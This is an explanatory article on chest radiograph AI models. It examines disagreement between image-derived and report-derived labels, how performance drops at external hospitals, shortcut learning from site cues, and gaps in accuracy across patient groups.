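| Consolidation | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.22–0.24 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Lung opacity | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.40–0.43 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

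Radiologists agree closely about what a report means but much less about what an image shows. For atelectasis and lung opacity in Cambridge, labels from images and labels from reports agree about as well as two image readers do, so reader disagreement alone could explain the gap between them. These figures can't be taken as a measure of what radiologists leave out of their reports.

Atelectasis shows how much the apparent number of omissions from reports can depend on one image reader. One reader marked atelectasis on 44 radiographs and the other on 165. The adjudicated counts match the second reader's in all three categories, which suggests that the senior radiologist followed that reader throughout. Of the 165 cases that were positive on the image after adjudication, 123 did not have a positive report label. If the first reader's view had prevailed, the reports would have had more atelectasis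 cases (58 or 68, depending on the report reader) than the images.

For consolidation, by contrast, the image readers agreed with each other much better than with the reports. Of 148 cases labelled positive from the report, 93 were not labelled positive from the image. The adjudicating radiologist attributed many of the disagreements to the missing clinical history, without which some readers choose the vaguer label "lung opacity". In MIMIC-CXR, one image reader marked consolidation on 181 radiographs and lung opacity on 23, while the other marked consolidation on 40 and lung opacity on 150. Their combined totals are close (204 and 190), so the two may well have been giving different names to many of the same patches.

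### Two sections of one report

For the MIMIC-CXR cases, the Cambridge radiologists labelled each report's findings section and impression separately, without software. The same radiologist had written both sections, looking at the same image with the same knowledge of the patient, yet the two sets of labels often disagree. The paper's text gives a mean kappa of 0.31 for the four main findings, but the values in its table (0.20 for atelectasis, 0.45 for consolidation, 0.38 for lung opacity and 0.33 for effusion) average 0.34.

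Missing text probably explains some of this disagreement. The findings sections have 182 positive labels for effusion and the impressions have 161, but with a kappa of 0.33, close to half of the effusions in the impressions must be absent from the findings. Radiologists rarely summarise something they haven't described, so some of the reports presumably have no findings section.

The counts for individual labels are more informative than the kappa:

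| Label | Positive in findings section | Positive in impression | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 188 | 101 | −46% |
| Atelectasis | 179 | 98 | −45% |
| Support devices | 235 | 132 | −44% |
| Lung opacity | 213 | 142 | −33% |
| Pleural effusion | 182 | 161 | −12% |
| Oedema | 106 | 102 | −4% |
| Pneumonia | 36 | 54 | +50% |

The changes vary widely between labels, whereas missing sections should affect all labels to a similar degree. Labels for large hearts, collapsed areas and tubes, which ward staff often know about already, drop by nearly half. Most effusion and oedema labels remain, and pneumonia, which is a diagnosis, becomes more common. We would expect this pattern if radiologists describe what they see and then select what matters for treatment.

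This selection carries over into the CheXpert labels, which come only from the impression. According to *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), the MIMIC-CXR labels also come from the impression, or from the findings section if a report has no impression. Two patients in MIMIC-CXR with equally enlarged hearts could therefore have different labels because their radiologists laid out the reports differently.

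### How the reference changes the ranking of models

Fytas and colleagues tested 34 models on the Cambridge cases. Some were existing classifiers that others had trained on public datasets, some were vision-language models tested zero-shot, and 10 were vision-language models fine-tuned on about 13,000 other Cambridge radiographs with report-derived labels. They ranked the models by AUROC, once against the image labels and once against each set of report labels, and compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

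$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of places model $i$ moves, and $n$ is the number of models. A value of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relation.

For pleural effusion, the correlation was about 0.96 across all 34 models, so the choice of reference labels hardly mattered. For atelectasis, it was between 0.80 and 0.87 across all the models, but only 0.21, give or take about 0.22, among the 10 fine-tuned vision-language models. A fine-tuned version of GLoRIA ranked first of the 34 for atelectasis against both sets of report labels, but ninth against the image labels. For consolidation, the best model against the image labels ranked thirteenth against the report labels.

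These shifts in rank reflect small differences in accuracy. Nine of the 10 fine-tuned models had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.77 for atelectasis on the image labels, each with a margin of error of about 0.04, so a small change in any model's AUROC reorders the list. With 10 models, one that moves six places lowers the correlation by 0.22 on its own. A hospital that chose the wrong model on this evidence would probably lose little accuracy, though it would have no good reason for its choice.

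Models trained on report-derived labels mostly had lower AUROCs against reports than against images, whereas they should have had higher ones if they faithfully reproduced reporting habits. For consolidation, the mean AUROC was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels. On the MIMIC-CXR cases, vision-language models fine-tuned on that dataset's report-derived labels reached about 0.93 for effusion against the image labels and between 0.82 and 0.86 against the report labels.

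Part of the explanation may be that Fytas and colleagues excluded uncertain labels, which makes a test easier by removing doubtful images. The adjudicated image labels included 248 uncertain ones, compared with 80 in the reports. Omissions in reports also don't necessarily lower AUROC. If radiologists mention only 30% of consolidations, as in the earlier example, and which ones they mention has nothing to do with the image, the model still ranks images with consolidation above images without it, so its AUROC against the image labels doesn't fall. At a threshold of 0.5, however, it would miss every consolidation. Omissions worsen the ranking only when they depend on something visible, for example if radiologists leave out mild cases or patients with tubes.

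One model seems to have shifted towards Cambridge's reporting habits. Fytas and colleagues took a classifier trained on six public datasets and trained it further on the Cambridge reports. For consolidation, its AUROC rose from about 0.75 to 0.78 against the Cambridge report labels but fell from 0.88 to 0.85 against the image labels. The evidence for a shift is weak because the confidence intervals overlap and six similar classifiers improved on both sets of labels.

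### Is an image reading the truth?

The radiologist who wrote the report had more information than those who read only the image, yet many researchers treat the image reading as the correct answer and the report as a noisy version of it. In 65 of the Stanford studies, the report recorded a pleural effusion that the image readers did not, and in 49 the same was true of oedema. Jain and colleagues found that these reports often used phrases such as "decreased" or "nearly resolved". The reporting radiologist had seen the earlier radiographs and could recognise the last traces of fluid, which someone looking at a single image would reasonably pass over. In such cases the report may well be the better guide to the patient's condition. But knowing the history can also mislead, because radiologists are more inclined to report what they have been told to expect.

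Oakden-Rayner accepts that a fever probably makes radiologists more likely to write "pneumonia", but argues that a blind reading may be more useful for training, since a model has only the image to learn from. This argument is good for training but weaker for testing, because a clinic wants to know whether the patient has the disease, and a model that agrees with a blind reader may share that reader's mistakes.

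Blinded readers also disagree a great deal. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021), Duggan, Reicher and colleagues had two separate panels of three American radiologists read 1,100 radiographs from five Indian hospitals. They measured agreement between individual readers with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa. It was 0.18 for nodules, 0.23 for oedema, 0.37 for pneumothorax, 0.44 for airspace opacity, and 0.51 for both cardiomegaly and fractures.

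The reasons for disagreement differed by finding. Readers missed some fractures, but almost always agreed once another panel member pointed them out. For oedema and heart size, readers saw the same thing but applied different thresholds. For opacities, they disagreed about which term to use. Adjudication can correct oversights, but it can't give readers a shared definition. Discussion raised agreement between the panels to 0.74 for fractures but only to 0.44 for oedema. In one case of suspected pneumothorax, the two panels reached opposite conclusions after discussion.

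Pehrson, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, gave six clinicians in Copenhagen a fixed labelling scheme for findings outside the lungs. The clinicians labelled 100 radiographs twice, at least three weeks apart, without clinical information. Overall kappa was 0.87, and they conclude that the labels are consistent and reliable. But agreement was only 0.25 on positive findings, compared with 0.97 on negative ones.

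Both results are possible because the study used a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at one half when there are two options. If two readers each mark a rare finding on three of 100 images, with no image in common, they agree only on the 94 images that neither marked. This kappa is then (0.94 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.88, while the ordinary kappa, which takes the rarity into account, is slightly below zero. The images in the Copenhagen study had been chosen for their lung findings, so many of the other labels were probably rare. The study shows that clinicians with a common scheme agree on what is absent, but not that a scheme makes them agree on what is present. It did not compare them with clinicians who had no scheme.

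Some studies give the reference reader more information. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, a radiologist set the reference with access to laboratory results, CT scans and the clinical history. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, three radiologists saw the original report, including the history, and sorted each case by urgency. They classed medical devices as clinically irrelevant and a pneumothorax as critical. A CT scan helps the reader judge the patient's actual condition more accurately, but seeing the original report may lead the reader to miss the same findings it omitted.

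Fytas and colleagues recommend image labels for testing whether a model detects what is visible, and report labels for testing whether it matches a radiologist's interpretation in context. This seems right for findings such as effusion, but for tuberculosis neither type of label replaces a sputum test.

### Error, disagreement and omission

A labelling priority is a decision, by a person or a profession, about what is worth recording. Labeller errors are not decisions of this kind. The NIH labels, for example, count air under the skin as lung disease, though nobody there decided that they should. Such errors are common. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the report text supported the experts in 61 of 71 disputed MIMIC-CXR cases and 64 of 70 disputed CheXpert cases. A model learns these errors as readily as it learns a radiologist's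 habits, so strange behaviour at a new hospital is not by itself evidence of labelling priorities.

Disagreement between readers matters only when a whole group uses the same threshold. If two radiologists in a department disagree about whether a heart is enlarged, a model trained on both learns something in between. The two Cambridge readers marked cardiomegaly on 27 and 9 of the 735 MIMIC-CXR radiographs, compared with 188 based on the findings sections written by Boston radiologists. Radiologists in Cambridge may be reluctant to judge heart size on a bedside image, where the heart looks larger than it is. But two readers are too few to establish a convention, especially since one marked cardiomegaly 153 times on the Cambridge hospital's own radiographs and the other 21.

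Deliberate omission shows a radiologist's priorities most clearly, because the radiologist sees the finding and decides that the colleague treating the patient doesn't need to hear about it. The best evidence for it is the drop in mentions from the findings section to the impression in the Boston reports, along with the devices left out of the reports that Olatunji and colleagues studied. Not all radiologists leave devices out, however. In the Cambridge cases, the first report reader found support devices in 284 reports, and the adjudicated image labels marked them on 274 radiographs. A model trained on the Cambridge reports would probably learn to flag a visible tube, while one trained on the reports in Olatunji and colleagues' sample would learn to leave most tubes unlabelled.

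## Tests on X-rays from other hospitals

An external test runs a model on radiographs from a hospital that supplied no training data. Of the tests described here, it comes closest to showing how the model would perform at the coughing man's clinic. But a poor score can have several causes, because the patients, the machines, the radiologists and often the labelling software all change at once, whereas a relabelling study changes only the label.

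Researchers can measure how much performance a model loses at a new hospital by comparing its AUROC there with its AUROC at the hospital where it was trained, or with the AUROC of a locally trained model on the same test images. The comparison between hospitals also depends on how hard each test set is, because models score higher when more of the cases are clear-cut. The comparison with a local model avoids this problem, but it favours the local model, which has been fitted to the site's labelling habits and other peculiarities.

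### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, knew of no earlier study that had tested radiology networks in this way. They used 158,323 frontal radiographs from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same type of neural network on the NIH images, on the Mount Sinai images and on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. These are the AUROCs for pneumonia:

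| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did worse on the other hospital's X-rays than on their own hospital's. Neither did clearly worse on the Indiana X-rays, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the test could have missed a real drop in performance.

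The model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so more than nine in ten of the pooled positives came from Mount Sinai and about four in five of the negatives came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUROC equal to the average of those two shares, about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this and got 0.861. Most of the model's apparent drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore came from losing the advantage of telling the two hospitals apart, which had little to do with detecting pneumonia.

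To confirm this, they drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was the same in all five sets, and only the way the cases were divided between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
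| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The model did better on the pooled test when the hospital more strongly predicted the label. This is good evidence that the networks used cues about which hospital an X-ray came from. The decline in performance on the Indiana X-rays is less certain, because the confidence intervals there are wide and overlap.

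Labelling also contributed to the gap in pneumonia prevalence that the networks used. Most of the Mount Sinai radiographs came from portable machines on inpatient wards, so many of the patients were very ill. But Zech and colleagues acknowledge that their software counted pneumonia as present at Mount Sinai whenever a radiologist raised it as a possibility, whereas the NIH software discarded hedged mentions. A network that recognised Mount Sinai radiographs could therefore learn to predict pneumonia more often there because of the looser labelling rule as well as the sicker patients, so site cues and labelling habits aren't always competing explanations.

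### How easily a network recognises a hospital

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. The metal letters that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

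A second network could tell every time whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%), so even a model built for a single hospital could use differences between the machines to help predict pneumonia.

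Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested how much of an image they could remove before a network could no longer identify which dataset it came from. They took 100,000 images each from ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, and gave them the same size and compression. Their best network scored 99% both on images cropped to the lungs with the top corners blacked out and on images of the heart and lungs alone. With only thin white outlines of the organs, it still scored 89%, compared with 25% for guessing.

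An outline has no brightness, texture or lettering, so the network must have used the shape and position of the organs. Dack and Dai suggest that these may reveal the patients' age or sex. The view is another likely clue, because AP views enlarge the heart and are far more common in CheXpert than in PadChest. But it can't be the only one. Rafferty and Rajan used only PA views from the same four datasets in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, and their network still recognised the source of about 98% of the images.

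These results show that images differ between hospitals, but not that diagnostic models use the difference. If a model is trained at one hospital, that hospital's signature appears on every image, with and without disease, so it can't help the model predict the labels. Only cues that vary within the hospital, such as the choice of machine or the presence of a chest drain, can help. Networks can exploit a hospital's signature when developers pool data from hospitals with different rates of disease, as in the Mount Sinai experiment. Most cross-dataset tests use models trained on a single source, so this shortcut can't explain the drop in performance in those tests.

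### Four datasets and seven architectures

Rafferty and Rajan (September 2025) trained seven types of network on each of the four datasets and tested each trained network on all four. They used six labels: no finding, pneumonia, pneumothorax, cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and "lung cancer". They kept only PA views and discarded many images from the most common class to balance the labels, which left between 14,180 and 35,892 images per dataset. They set aside a tenth of each dataset for testing.

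In *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019) had run a similar test on the same four datasets, with one type of network and eight labels, five of which were much the same as Rafferty and Rajan's. They kept AP as well as PA views, giving them between 111,176 and 249,995 images per dataset, and trained on 70% of the images. In the table below, each range runs from the lowest to the highest average AUROC among Rafferty and Rajan's seven networks, and the figure in brackets is from Pooch and colleagues.

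| Trained on | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.87–0.92 (0.83) | 0.48–0.54 (0.68) | 0.51–0.69 (0.74) | 0.72–0.90 (0.79) |
| CheXpert | 0.48–0.61 (0.79) | 0.74–0.85 (0.80) | 0.56–0.70 (0.79) | 0.54–0.88 (0.82) |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.48–0.74 (0.80) | 0.50–0.58 (0.76) | 0.76–0.89 (0.83) | 0.49–0.86 (0.82) |
| PadChest | 0.81–0.83 (0.73) | 0.53–0.65 (0.68) | 0.48–0.68 (0.71) | 0.92–0.94 (0.83) |

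Many of Rafferty and Rajan's results on X-rays from other hospitals are close to guessing. They also report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between the share of positive cases a model finds and the share of its alerts that are correct. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positives, which averages about 0.17 across their six labels. The seven networks trained on MIMIC-CXR scored 0.36 to 0.70 on that dataset, but six of them scored between 0.16 and 0.19 on CheXpert. Every network trained on PadChest scored more than 0.5 lower on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR than on PadChest.

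They then applied the operating thresholds that had worked best on each network's original dataset, and most networks raised far too many alerts. For example, ResNet50 trained on ChestX-ray14 ranked the PadChest images well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but its specificity there was only 18%. On MIMIC-CXR its sensitivity was 99.9% and its specificity 0.1%, so it raised nearly every possible alert. The paper's text swaps these last two figures, but its table must be right, because the reported F1 score of 0.286, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, would be close to zero for a model that raised almost no alerts.

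### Can labels account for the losses?

Differences in labelling do not seem to be the main cause of poor transfer, because Rafferty and Rajan's networks did not transfer best between datasets with similar labels. Networks trained on MIMIC-CXR scored only 0.50 to 0.58 on CheXpert, even though the two datasets use the same label list and labelling software. Transfer between PadChest and ChestX-ray14 was much better in both directions, although PadChest's labels come from Spanish reports and ChestX-ray14's come from English reports through different software.

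The Boston and Stanford radiologists may still have had different reporting habits, and the labels also contain plain errors. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to judge 120 images from each of these datasets, 20 per label. The table shows how often each radiologist agreed with the label.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Cardiomegaly | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
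| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |
| All | 52%, 59% | 49%, 50% |

The lung cancer figures probably exaggerate the errors, because Rafferty and Rajan used "lung cancer" as the new name for the datasets' "lung lesion" label, which also covers lesions that aren't cancer. The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images.

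A short calculation gives a rough idea of how much damage such labels could do. Let $A$ be the AUROC a model would have against perfect labels. Suppose that a share $\pi_1$ of the images labelled positive really have the finding, and so do a share $\pi_0$ of those labelled negative. If the errors have nothing to do with how the image looks, the measured AUROC is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (\pi_1 - \pi_0)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

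According to the audit's figures, $\pi_1$ is about 0.5 for CheXpert. If we take $\pi_0$ as zero, a model with a true AUROC of 0.87, which is typical of the Boston-trained networks on Boston data, would score about 0.69 at Stanford. For the score to fall to 0.51, real findings would have to be almost as common among X-rays labeled negative as among those labeled positive. Labels that bad would also be nearly useless for training, but most of the networks trained on CheXpert scored above 0.8 against those same labels.

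Those home scores are too high for random labelling errors. With $\pi_1$ at 0.5, even a perfect model would score only 0.75. Either the two radiologists missed findings, or the labelling errors follow something visible in the images and the networks learned to reproduce them. In the second case, the labels would contribute to the loss at other hospitals, but they can't fully explain it. With the same kind of labels as Rafferty and Rajan's networks, the Boston-trained model of Pooch and colleagues scored 0.76 on CheXpert, only 0.04 below the 0.80 of the model trained there.

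The results of training on CheXpert and testing on PadChest are even harder to attribute to labels. All seven networks had the same training labels, test images and test labels, but their AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.88. ResNet50 scored 0.59, and ResNet101, a deeper version of the same design, scored 0.88. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the type of network, but these results don't fit that conclusion.

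Their training protocol may be responsible for much of the loss. They trained each network once, from a single random seed, so the difference between ResNet50 and ResNet101 could be due to chance. Their training sets were also much smaller than those of Pooch and colleagues. Rare labels add noise too, since PadChest had only 48 pneumothorax images after the selection, which leaves about five for testing. But one label in six can account for at most half of the gap between 0.54 and 0.88. An undetected difference in how the image files were scaled could also raise all the scores at a new hospital and produce the large number of alerts. Restricting the test to PA views should have made transfer easier, so it probably doesn't explain the loss. We would need repeated runs, changing one of these choices at a time, to know which mattered.

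### Models that kept their accuracy

Rajpurkar and colleagues found that models performed only slightly worse on X-rays from another hospital. They ran the ten best models available from a public CheXpert competition, each a combination of 8 to 32 networks, on 420 NIH radiographs without further training. The average AUROC for five findings was 0.897, compared with 0.924 on Stanford's own test set. Both tests used labels derived from the images.

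With thresholds set to match the specificity of individual radiologists, the models were at least as sensitive as the radiologists for four of the five findings. For example, they detected 62% of enlarged hearts, while the radiologists detected 49%. But the models detected only 44% of consolidation cases, compared with 46% for the radiologists.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also had a physician photograph the Stanford test images on a computer screen with an iPhone. The photographs had glare, odd angles and interference patterns, but the average AUROC fell only from 0.924 to 0.916. The labels and patients were unchanged, so the drop directly measures the effect of one large change in the images. Other changes, such as a move from standing patients to patients in bed, could still do more harm.

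The most relevant result for the coughing man is on tuberculosis. None of the ten models had been trained on a tuberculosis label, but their consolidation scores served as a stand-in. The models had an average AUROC of 0.851 on two public tuberculosis collections, one from Shenzhen in China and one from Montgomery County in the United States. Individual models ranged from 0.815 to 0.893. Some models trained specifically for tuberculosis had done no better on the same collections, though others had reached 0.99.

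This task was easier than the clinic's because every image in the Shenzhen collection was either normal or showed signs of tuberculosis. A model could do well by detecting that something was wrong with the lungs. The researchers' analysis is consistent with this. How well a model detected consolidation at Stanford explained only 1% of the variation in its tuberculosis results, while its average over all five findings explained 78%. A doctor whose patients also have pneumonia, heart failure and old scars needs the model to distinguish these from tuberculosis, and the test didn't measure that ability.

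Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected heatmaps of the regions that most influenced a model and took them as a sign that it relied on disease rather than site cues. Later evidence makes this less convincing. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a common type of network on ChestX-ray14. On the Stanford images, the brightest point of its heatmap fell inside the radiologists' outline of the finding 58% of the time, compared with 89% for a point chosen by a radiologist. Heatmaps for wrong alerts at Stanford were just as concentrated on the chest as those for correct alerts.

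Transfer also looks good when the task is simply to separate normal from abnormal radiographs. Pan, Agarwal and Merck (2019), in *Generalizable Inter-Institutional Classification of Abnormal Chest Radiographs Using Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained models on the NIH images and on images from Rhode Island Hospital. They describe a decrease of 3.6% to 5.2% on external data, measured against locally trained models. The full results, which Ridley, in *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data*, set out for one type of network, look different when compared with the home scores:

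| Trained on | AUROC at the NIH | AUROC at Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.900 | 0.924 |
| Rhode Island | 0.855 | 0.960 |

The NIH model scored higher on Rhode Island images than on NIH images, but the paper counts this as a decrease because the local model scored even higher there. Both models did better on the Rhode Island images, presumably because these were easier to classify or more accurately labelled. In a recent competition, organisers tested models on Spanish images and on an NIH sample whose labels radiologists had confirmed. The competition report, *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), similarly cautions that the two sets differ in both images and labels, so comparing them can't show that external tests are easier or that models now transfer reliably.

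### Thirteen hospitals in Thailand

The largest recent success comes from Thailand, where tuberculosis is common. In *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system developed on 874,858 radiographs from Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok. Several of them work for Perceptra, the company behind the system. Its nine labels include tuberculosis. The average AUROC was 0.994 on 19,871 test images from Siriraj and 0.970 on 5,992 images from 13 hospitals across Thailand. The AUROC for tuberculosis fell from 0.983 to 0.945.

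The carried-over thresholds did less well, with average sensitivity dropping from 92% to 82%. Sensitivity for atelectasis dropped from 91% to 67%, although its AUROC at the 13 hospitals was still 0.983. The 67% is imprecise because only 118 of the hospitals' images showed atelectasis.

Shared national practice is a plausible reason for the good ranking. Radiologists in one country may train in similar ways, use words such as "opacity" alike and be equally ready to suspect tuberculosis. If so, the machines and patients were new but the labelling rule was much the same, and the result is little evidence of how well the system would work abroad.

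However, the study can't confirm this, because its labels didn't come straight from the reports. Software extracted the first labels for the Siriraj images, and chest radiologists then corrected them. Radiologists also confirmed every label in the test sets, which would have removed many of the differences in reporting between the 13 hospitals. A standard shared by the reviewing radiologists could therefore explain the result just as well as habits shared by the radiologists who wrote the reports. Chamveha and colleagues could tell these explanations apart by also scoring the system against the hospitals' original reports.

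The images were also unusually uniform. The development set included only adult PA radiographs of good technical quality, and no bedside images. The AUROC for pleural effusion at Siriraj rounds to 1.000, probably because the test set had few borderline cases or because the reviewers tended to accept the labels they were shown. By comparison, the two Cambridge consultants fell well short of complete agreement about effusions.

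A model can transfer well to hospitals in another country. The network that Chapagai and colleagues trained on the American NIH images scored 0.829 on NIH images and 0.893 on VinDr-CXR, from two hospitals in Hanoi, for the same ten findings. The NIH labels were derived from radiology reports, while the Vietnamese labels were the consensus of five radiologists. The researchers think the cleaner labels explain the higher score. The Vietnamese images, all PA views of adults, may also have been easier to read.

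### Patients whom the average conceals

A model can keep its average score at a new hospital and still perform poorly for some groups of patients there. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) reported that models trained on public datasets were more likely to miss disease in under-served groups, including women, Black and Hispanic patients, and people with low incomes.

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues examined an existing model trained on more than 800,000 radiographs from India and the United States. They kept the network fixed, trained small classifiers on its feature vectors with CheXpert labels, and tested them on other CheXpert patients. They resampled the test patients so that differences in age, race and disease frequency between the groups couldn't account for the results. They measured sensitivity minus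 the false alarm rate, at a threshold that gave a 20% false alarm rate overall. Compared with the average over all groups, this measure was 7% to 8% lower for women on "no finding" and 11% to 12% lower for Black patients on pleural effusion. A network trained on CheXpert in the usual way had smaller gaps and was more accurate overall, so wider training data didn't prevent the gaps.

Rafferty and Rajan broke down the results of one network by age and sex. These are AUROCs on the dataset that each model was trained on, with the group's share of the images in brackets:

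| Group | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.80 (34%) | 0.90 (45%) | 0.91 (53%) |
| Men | 0.85 (66%) | 0.93 (55%) | 0.96 (47%) |
| Under 40 | 0.60 (19%) | 0.85 (32%) | 0.68 (6%) |
| 40 to 64 | 0.88 (49%) | 0.94 (56%) | 0.97 (31%) |
| 65 and over | 0.75 (32%) | 0.61 (12%) | 0.82 (63%) |

They attribute the gaps to under-representation, but the PadChest results don't fit that explanation. PadChest has more women than men and twice as many patients over 65 as between 40 and 64, yet women and patients over 65 have the lower scores. Some of the figures are also uncertain because they rest on few images. The reported proportions imply that only about 130 of the PadChest test images came from people under 40, and those images had to cover all six labels.

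The model's average performance could therefore differ at a new hospital with a different mix of patients, even if it worked as well for each group as it did at the original hospital. Labels complicate this comparison too, because in all these tests they come from radiology reports. If radiologists mention a finding less often in one group, a model that copies the omission looks accurate for that group, while a model that detects the finding appears to raise false alarms.

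### From the NIH to Stanford

Three of these studies trained models on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on images from Stanford, with very different results. The average AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.54 for Rafferty and Rajan, 0.68 for Pooch and colleagues, and 0.82 for Chapagai and colleagues.

The difference between 0.68 and 0.82 may be partly due to labels. Pooch and colleagues used labels derived from reports for the Stanford images, whereas Chapagai and colleagues used the consensus of three or five radiologists who looked at the images. The two averages shared seven of their eight labels, and the models had similar scores (0.83 and 0.86) on images from the same source as their training data. But Chapagai and colleagues tested on only 720 images, and the models were also trained differently.

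Even their model, which ranked X-rays well, was of little use for some findings at the thresholds chosen on NIH data. It detected 42% of oedema cases at the NIH but fewer than 1% at Stanford, where its AUROC for oedema was still above 0.82. Rafferty and Rajan's networks instead raised too many alerts.

Worse images, different labels, a different mix of patients, a badly placed threshold or an unlucky training run can lower a model's score in an external test. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change one and keep the others constant, as Zech and colleagues did with prevalence and Rajpurkar and colleagues did with photographs.

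## Experiments that isolate differences in labelling

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals differ only in how they label images. Hospitals A and B receive the same 1,000 radiographs, of which 200 show minor atelectasis, and a network cannot tell those 200 apart. Radiologists at A report the atelectasis in 160 of them and radiologists at B report it in 40, and which cases they report is random.

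A model trained on A's labels learns to give each of the 200 images a score of 0.8, the share that carry the label, and every other image a score of 0. With a threshold of 0.5 it flags all 200. By A's labels, 80% of these alerts are correct, but by B's labels only 20% are. The AUROC stays high because most of the comparisons involve the 800 clear images, which the model always ranks below the 200. A tie counts as half, so the two figures are

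$$\text{AUROC}_A = \frac{800 + \tfrac12 \cdot 40}{840} = 0.98, \qquad \text{AUROC}_B = \frac{800 + \tfrac12 \cdot 160}{960} = 0.92$$

A model trained at B would rank the images in the same order, but it would give each of the 200 a score of 0.2 and flag none of them. Hospital B can choose a threshold that flags every collapse or none, but no threshold picks out only the 40 cases its radiologists mention.

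AUROC falls much further when the hospitals label different appearances. Suppose that 100 of the 200 images show thin bands of collapse and the other 100 show larger patches, and that A labels only the bands and B only the patches. A's model gives images with bands a score of 1 and all others 0. Under B's labels, every positive image has the same score as the 800 clear images and a lower score than the 100 with bands, so the AUROC is 400/900, or 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

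A little overlap in what the hospitals label hides most of this. If each hospital labels 90% of its preferred kind and 10% of the other, A's model scores the patches 0.1, still just above the clear images, and its AUROC by B's labels is 0.90. Real networks are noisier and would score some clear lungs higher than the patches. Even so, a high AUROC can coexist with a large disagreement about what to report.

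### Models from four datasets

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues examined whether real datasets differ in this way. They took one frontal view per patient from ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, over 200,000 radiographs in total. They also used 3,267 radiographs from Indiana and two sets of NIH images that radiologists had relabelled. Google's panels had labelled one set of 1,695 images. The other set came from a Kaggle competition, for which a single radiologist had marked each of 30,227 images for lung opacity.

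They read the label descriptions and matched 18 labels across the datasets by hand. For each dataset, they trained three networks from different random starting points (seeds) and averaged the scores.

They also wanted to exclude losses that come only from a badly placed threshold. For every model and test set they took the best threshold $t$ and rescaled the scores so that it became 0.5:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x}{2t} & \text{if } x \le t \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{1-x}{2(1-t)} & \text{if } x > t \end{cases}$$

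With $t$ at 0.8, for example, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The rescaling keeps the scores in order, so it can't change the AUROC of a single network, but it does affect comparisons of which images two models flag. The rescaling also requires the correct answers for the test set, which a clinic installing a model wouldn't have, so the comparison shows each model at its best.

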